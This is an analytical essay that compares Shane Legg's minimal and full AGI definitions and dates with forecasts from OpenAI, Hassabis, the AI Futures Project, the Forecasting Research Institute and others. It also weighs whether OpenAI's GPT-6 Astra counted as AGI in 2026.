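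## How to compare Legg's definition and dates with other people's

Legg meets people who expect AGI in three years and others who expect it in 15 or 20. He told Google DeepMind's podcast that when he asks what they mean, he often finds that they are using different definitions, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen. We can test this by placing each definition on his scale and checking whether the dates still differ. Some of the differences disappear, but others grow because one of the forecasts with the latest dates is for something easier than full AGI.

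### Work and money

OpenAI defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). This definition doesn't match a fixed point on Legg's scale. A minimal AGI might not meet it, because much valuable work needs skills that typical people don't have. A system could also meet it without being a minimal AGI, because it could outperform humans at most of this work and still fail at ordinary things, such as learning a card game from a friend.

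The definition is harder for an AI without a body to meet if physical work counts. The wording above doesn't exclude physical work, while 凤凰网 describes OpenAI's definition as covering cognitive labour only. If physical work made up 40% of the value of all work, such an AI would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of cognitive work to exceed half of the total, compared with just over half if only cognitive work counted.

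Legg objects more strongly to a purely financial test. When Fry asked him about the proposal that an AGI should be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million, he replied that a lot of people would struggle to do that, and that a trading algorithm might manage it but be able to do nothing else. OpenAI's definition largely excludes such narrow systems, because valuable work is so varied. It is still far too hard for any individual to meet, since nobody outperforms other people at most jobs.

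Some definitions of AGI use criteria other than the range of a system's abilities. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), contrasts OpenAI's definition with efficient learning, which it attributes to François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, and faster scientific research, which it attributes to Anthropic. An AI could speed up research enormously and still be unable to learn an office job over a year, so a forecast for one ability doesn't apply to the other.

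### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on cognitive tests. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
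| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This standard is higher than minimal AGI on academic subjects. Most people couldn't answer the sample questions about the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Gary Marcus, who had complained that Legg's definition was too easy, is a coauthor.

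The higher standard probably makes little difference to the date, because AI is already strong in the areas where the standard is higher. GPT-5 got 19 of the 20 points for knowledge and mathematics. It got none for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning new information. Typical people have this ability too, and the lack of it is close to the weakness in continual learning that Legg considers important. Forecasts of AGI by this definition and forecasts of minimal AGI therefore mostly depend on the same improvements.

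The totals are easy to misread, though. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 100 around the start of 2029. But the memory storage score didn't improve at all between the two models, so a straight line through it never reaches the maximum of ten. A system could score 90 with no ability to store memories, and Legg still wouldn't count it as AGI. The scores are also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only these two models, and AI has improved a great deal since GPT-5.

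### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed ten very different tasks. AGI Society notes that they would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Some of the tasks are fairly ordinary, such as following a new film or learning a new video game. Three are exceptional: writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and making a Nobel-worthy discovery.

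An AI that succeeds at eight of the ten tasks must manage at least one of the three exceptional ones. That is far more than minimal AGI requires but less than full AGI, which would need all three and much else. Yet an AI could pass and still lack some ordinary ability that isn't on the list, so passing wouldn't prove that it was even a minimal AGI.

The two men bet on whether AI would reach eight by the end of 2027, which is also the deadline for Legg's 65% forecast. Marcus could still win the bet even if Legg is right about minimal AGI.

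### "All the cognitive capabilities"

In September 2026 Legg cowrote the launch essay of the DeepMind Institute with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, his fellow cofounder of DeepMind. As Constantin reported, they define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That definition sounds much more demanding than minimal AGI.

This could mean either minimal or full AGI. If "the human brain" refers to a typical brain, it means minimal AGI. The essay gives some support to this reading, because it predicts that AI will "soon" overcome its remaining failures at basic tasks, and those failures are what separate current AI from minimal AGI.

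Hassabis clearly means full AGI when he uses almost the same words on his own. He said in an interview published by CMSWire that AGI needs all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", including those of the scientists and artists we most admire. He wants a system that can come up with a breakthrough conjecture as well as solve one. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be enough for him, because Riemann supplied the conjecture.

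The essay probably means full AGI, since it uses the word "all" and Hassabis signed it. If so, the word "soon" in the essay applies to the basic failures, not to AGI as the essay defines it.

### Matching the dates

Legg and his cofounder Hassabis don't seem to disagree much about when AGI will arrive, although Hassabis's date of around 2030 seems later than Legg's. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, Legg would expect full AGI three to six years later, between 2030 and 2033. On the same definition, Hassabis's date is at the early end of that range.

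With other forecasters, the disagreements are real:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Place on Legg's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Minimal AGI |
| Hassabis | All human cognitive capabilities | Around 2030 | Full AGI |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Close to full AGI |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Above minimal AGI, below full AGI |
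| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Close to full AGI, probably with physical work added |

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects faster progress than Legg does once AI is near human level. Its forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) has the same deadline as Legg's forecast for minimal AGI, and the top of its range is also 65%, but it is for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which is much harder than matching typical people. The project gives this, which is close to Legg's full AGI, a chance of between one in three and two in three before 2028. If full AGI takes at least three years after minimal AGI, as Legg expects, it has almost no chance of arriving by then.

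Legg and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still disagree when their definitions are matched. The panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) gives dates some 20 years later than Legg's dates for minimal AGI. Its milestone, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), is much harder than minimal AGI, but any full AGI would pass it, because an AI that equals the best lawyer is better than nine lawyers in ten. If minimal AGI arrives by the end of 2028, Legg's interval implies that AI will reach the panel's milestone by 2034. The panel's medians are at least 13 years later than that, and they are conditional on the milestone being reached this century.

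Timing may explain part of the gap. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the year's AI results in mathematics and before OpenAI released Astra. Some members would presumably give earlier dates now, but only a very large revision would bring their dates close to Legg's.

Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). Full automation probably includes plumbing and other physical work, which Legg leaves out of both levels, so some of the gap between their dates comes from robotics. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Legg hasn't given a probability for that, but his interval of three to six years suggests a lower one. Erdil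 therefore seems to think both a very fast outcome and a slow one are more likely than Legg does, which a comparison of their headline dates, 2028 and 2040, wouldn't show.

Legg's explanation fits Hassabis's forecast well and Erdil's partly. It doesn't account for the other two forecasts, which differ from Legg's because the forecasters expect faster or slower progress than he does.

### Had AGI arrived by September 2026?

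OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to an account quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

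He was more direct in a separate interview, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then announced that "AGI has arrived", citing Astra's abilities. AGI Society noted that neither man had named a definition or a test. Kagi News nevertheless reported that OpenAI had said Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is a stronger claim than Brockman made at the briefing.

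Legg told the *Financial Times* that such declarations were premature. According to 凤凰网, he acknowledged that the models could do some impressive things but didn't think they met even OpenAI's definition. The reply was clever because it doesn't depend on anyone accepting minimal AGI as the standard.

Legg's doubt that Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI is reasonable, because the burden of proof is on those who say that AGI is here. OpenAI lists circuit-board design, tax returns and financial modelling among the work Astra can automate. It also reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests for AI agents. The list doesn't settle the question because it covers only a few valuable jobs, and the definition requires most valuable work. The scores don't settle it either, because developers choose hard tasks for such tests on purpose, so a score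 of 41% doesn't mean that Astra can do 41% of jobs. To show that Astra qualifies, OpenAI would need to compare it with workers across the economy and weight the results by value.

Astra has a better case if we compare it with typical people. It used fewer actions than the median human on nearly every level of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, inventing its own notation as it played. It can also work on a varied project for days without help, according to 虎嗅网. If a person did all this, we wouldn't doubt their general intelligence. On this view, it is unfair to deny Astra the term because of some remaining weaknesses, since every person has weaknesses too.

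虎嗅网 gives two reasons for doubt. The first is that Astra could complete jobs of up to 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only up to 70 minutes at 80%. This is weak evidence about minimal AGI without results for typical people, who would also often fail at a 12-hour technical job. The second, stronger reason is that Astra discarded the notation it had invented when a task ended, and couldn't build on it in the next one. People routinely carry what they learn from one task to another, so an adversarial team could use this weakness against Astra.

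All three men have commercial interests in the answer. Brockman's company sells Astra, Legg works for a competitor, and Huang's company sells the chips such models need. But Legg's position is consistent with what he said nine months before the release, when he named continual learning as a weakness.

### Is the term still useful?

Siegler concluded from the briefing that AGI has become a marketing term, which a company can use freely because nobody could ever agree on what it means. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it under-defined. According to Hassabis's interviewer in CMSWire, Altman would like everyone to agree that AGI has already happened and to talk about superintelligence instead. Hassabis rejected this and said that AGI has always had a scientific definition, but Legg proposed the name without defining it and now thinks that may have been a mistake.

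The best evidence that the term "AGI" is too vague is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. The companies had made some of its terms depend on the arrival of AGI, but later replaced that trigger with a fixed period, 虎嗅网 reports. A date is much easier to enforce. Using "superintelligence" instead would not solve the problem, because Legg has repeatedly failed to define that word to his own satisfaction.

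Legg expects the arguments to fade as AI becomes so broadly capable that people just call it AGI. 虎嗅网 goes further and argues that the continuing dispute proves AGI hasn't arrived, since its arrival would end the dispute. That doesn't follow, because if a minimal AGI appeared tomorrow, people who use the word as Hassabis does would still deny that it was AGI, and they would be right by their own definition.

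Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2026 that definitions matter more as AGI gets closer. Legg's forecasts illustrate why. In 2009 his 90% range for human-level AI was 18 years wide, so a gap of a few years between two kinds of AGI hardly mattered. In November 2026 he gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving within about 13 months. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, a gap several times longer than those 13 months, so anyone who confuses the two could prepare for the wrong one. Forecasters can avoid the confusion by stating which ability they mean, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it specified 90th-percentile professionals.
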